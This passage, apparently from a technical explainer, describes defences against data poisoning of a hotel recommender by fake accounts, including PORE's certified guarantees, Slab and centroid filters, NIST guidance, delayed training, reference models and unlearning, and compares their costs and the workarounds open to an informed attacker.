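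3. Count how many of these recommenders chose each item for a given user, and show the user the $N$ items with the most votes.
4. Calculate how many of these items must stay on the list whatever the fake users do.

The guarantee works because a fake user can affect only the models whose samples include that user. Suppose 100 models each vote for one hotel to recommend to Ana. The Harbour gets 50 votes, the Station 30, the Garden 12 and the Abbey eight, and the site shows her the top two. If the samples of at most ten models contain fakes, an attacker can change at most ten votes. He could move ten from the Station to the Garden, which would then beat the Station by 22 to 20. He couldn't push the Harbour out of the top two, so one of the two original recommendations is certain to stay. If fakes could reach only eight models, both would stay.

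PORE guarantees that at least $r$ of the $N$ recommendations survive any attack with up to $e$ fake users. The value of $r$ depends on the user and falls as $e$ rises. Jia and colleagues normally trained 100,000 small models, each on a random sample of 200 of the 943 users in MovieLens-100K or 500 of the 6,040 users in MovieLens-1M. Because they estimated the votes from these samples, the calculated $r$ can be wrong, but the chance that it is wrong for one or more users is at most 0.1%.

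The protection weakens quickly as fakes are added. If each model trains on a sample of 200 users from MovieLens-100K, a single fake user appears in about 21% of samples. With ten fake users, about 91% of samples contain at least one. Samples of 50 would reduce the 91% to 42%, but each model would have much less data to learn from.

With no attack, PORE was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender. With somewhat larger samples of 300 and 1,000 users, the share of top-ten recommendations that users really wanted changed as follows.

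| Dataset | Base recommender | Ordinary | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Compares items | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100K | Learns to rank (BPR) | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M | Compares items | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | Learns to rank (BPR) | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The main drawback is the computation needed to train the models, though they can train in parallel. Far fewer than 100,000 models are enough for good recommendations, but using fewer weakens the guarantee. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 on a dataset of ten million ratings.

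This guarantee does little to stop a hotel owner from promoting the Mill. If nine of Ana's ten recommendations are certain to survive, the Mill can still take the tenth place, and it could do the same on every guest's list. Only a guarantee that all ten survive would rule this out. Jia and colleagues leave promotion of a chosen item to future work, and say the aim would be an upper limit on how many genuine users see it.

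Such a limit could work by the same counting. In the example with ten changeable votes, the Mill can get at most ten and the Station keeps at least 20, so the Mill can't enter Ana's top two. But the tenth hotel on a longer list may have only a few votes, so a few fakes could be enough to displace it.

PORE's guarantee also assumes that each fake user can rate every item. In MovieLens-100K, one such user could add 1,682 ratings, or 1.7% of the genuine total. Jia and colleagues expect a stronger guarantee if each fake user can rate only a limited number of items, which is another reason to cap ratings per user.

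*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), a later method for recommenders built on graphs, shows why. It adopts PORE's definition of robustness but deletes random users and random interactions before making recommendations. All the fakes disappear with probability

$$\bigl(p_n+(1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\bigr)^{\rho},$$

where $p_n$ is the chance of deleting a user, $p_e$ is the chance of deleting an interaction, and each of the $\rho$ fake users has $\tau$ interactions. With $p_n=0.5$, $p_e=0.9$ and three fakes, this probability is 50% if each fake has five interactions and 13% if each has 50. Deleting 90% of interactions would of course also remove most of what genuine guests have revealed.

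### Filters for models that learn continuously

PORE trains its models from scratch, which doesn't suit a site that updates its model after every interaction. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, the 2019 study by Wang and colleagues discussed earlier, examined four filters for such a model, in this case a classifier with two classes. Besides the weak limit on the size of each example, it covers three stricter filters:

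- A labelling oracle lets the attacker supply an example but not its label. On a booking site, a guest could choose which room to book, while check-in records would establish whether the stay took place.
- A centroid filter rejects examples too far from the average of their class.
- The Slab filter also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line that joins the two averages.

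Suppose the averages of the two classes are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A genuine example of the second class at (2, 3) and a fake one at (−1, 0) are both three units from their class average, so the centroid filter treats them alike. Slab counts only horizontal distance here, so the genuine example scores zero and the fake scores three. It therefore rejects examples that resemble the wrong class but not those that are unusual in other ways.

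In the experiments, Slab often stopped the attacker from reaching the target while accepting 70% to 80% of the genuine data. The attacker knew each filter's rules and settings, which made this stricter than most tests of defences. Wang and colleagues didn't test the labelling oracle.

Protection also depends on how easy the learning problem is. They show this with two cases in which the attacker adds one fake for every ten genuine examples. In the easy case, a single number determines the label. Each genuine example teaches the model everything it needs, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the genuine examples. The hard case has 10,000 separate features, and each genuine example teaches the model about only one. The attacker can then almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million genuine examples, even though each feature appears about 100 times among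 them.

The experiments on real data followed this pattern. When 10% of the stream was fake, error rates were lowest for tumour measurements, with nine features, and highest for film reviews, with 100. Images of digits and clothing, which have 784 features but a regular structure, fell in between. A recommender with thousands of hotels probably resembles the film reviews, because a guest's click gives evidence about only a few hotels.

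Most of the lowest error rates came from filters set to keep 70% or 90% of the genuine examples. An operator using such a filter should expect to lose 10% to 30% of its genuine data, and the discarded data will tend to come from unusual customers.

### Operating measures

Some measures protect the training process without changing the model. NIST's voluntary guidance, last updated in March 2025, covers several of them. It reviews methods that researchers have tested, such as removing suspicious training data, voting among models, and trimmed losses like TRIM. It also recommends ordinary security practices, including access controls and records of where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. These practices help against someone who breaks into the database, but not against a fake guest, because the log records his clicks accurately.

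NIST says that operators can usually detect attacks on a model's overall performance by monitoring its accuracy, but it calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging". Promoting one hotel is a targeted attack. A fake profile that promotes the Mill may leave overall accuracy unchanged. RONI, a method that leaves out any training example that lowers accuracy, could then miss it, so the operator should also monitor how often each hotel appears.

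Holding back new data and returning to an old model are both sensible engineering practices, but NIST's lists of poisoning mitigations don't include them. The figures below are calculated from the hotel example, not measured in tests.

**Holding data back.** If the fraud team has a 10% chance of finding any given fake account each day, waiting 14 days before training on new data keeps out 77% of the fakes. But the delay also means the model misses recent changes in demand. When genuine demand is growing by 0.3 rooms a day, the forecast is about four rooms lower than it would be without the delay. The operator can vary the delay by type of data, for example by training on clicks after two days but counting a booking in full only after the stay. An attacker can respond by keeping the fake accounts inconspicuous for longer.

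**A trusted reference model.** The operator trains a second model only on paid stays by established customers, then compares the two rankings. If the Mill is fifth in the live model and 80th in the reference, someone should investigate before penalising it, because a hotel that has just become popular will show the same gap. The comparison fails if the attacker pays for stays through old accounts.

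Restoring a saved model works well after a sudden attack. In the slow attack, the forecast was 27 rooms too high after 100 days, and the version from 30 days earlier was already about 18 rooms too high. Restoring that version would remove only a third of the error and discard a month of genuine changes in demand. The operator needs versions from before the attack began and the raw data since then, so that it can retrain without the fakes.

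Removing false data from a trained model is called unlearning. The most reliable method is to delete the false records and retrain. Poison forensics, a technique NIST describes, can help find those records by tracing a detected attack back to the training examples responsible. Retraining takes less computation if the operator has divided its users into separate groups and trained one model on each. With 100 groups and 20 fake accounts, at most 20 models need retraining. Influence functions take less computation than retraining, but they remove the effect of the false data only approximately. None of these methods removes the genuine clicks that the feedback loop has added.

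### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it limits | Basis | Cost | What an informed attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps and lower weight for new accounts | Repeated activity by each account | Calculation | Less data from active guests and new accounts | Use more accounts, or create them early |
| More weight for paid stays | Fake clicks and searches | Calculation | Slower learning about new hotels | Book his own rooms |
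| Adversarial training | Promotion, with mixed results | Experiments on recommenders | More training time; accuracy rose in tests | Prepare profiles against a defended model |
| PORE | Loss of good recommendations | Proof and experiments | Thousands of models to train | Take one of the places without a guarantee, or exceed the number of fakes |
| Slab filter | Examples that resemble the wrong class | Proof and experiments on classifiers | Some genuine data, often 10% to 30% | Nothing under some conditions; otherwise stay inside the filter |
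| Holding data back | Fakes found during the delay | Calculation | An older model | Wait |
| Reference model | Unexplained rises that would go unnoticed | Reasoning | A second model to train | Pay for stays |
| Old versions and removal | Bias that remains after discovery | Calculation | Storage, retraining and some recent data | Attack slowly |

An attacker who knows about one of these defences can often get around it, but doing so usually takes more money, time or effort. For example, a hotel owner can get around the extra weight for verified guests by paying for stays, but this means paying commission and filling rooms. If the site also caps stays per customer and waits for checkout before training on them, the owner has to find more people and start earlier. An operator can test such a combination by telling hired testers exactly how it works and measuring how much they spend to move one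 hotel up the page.
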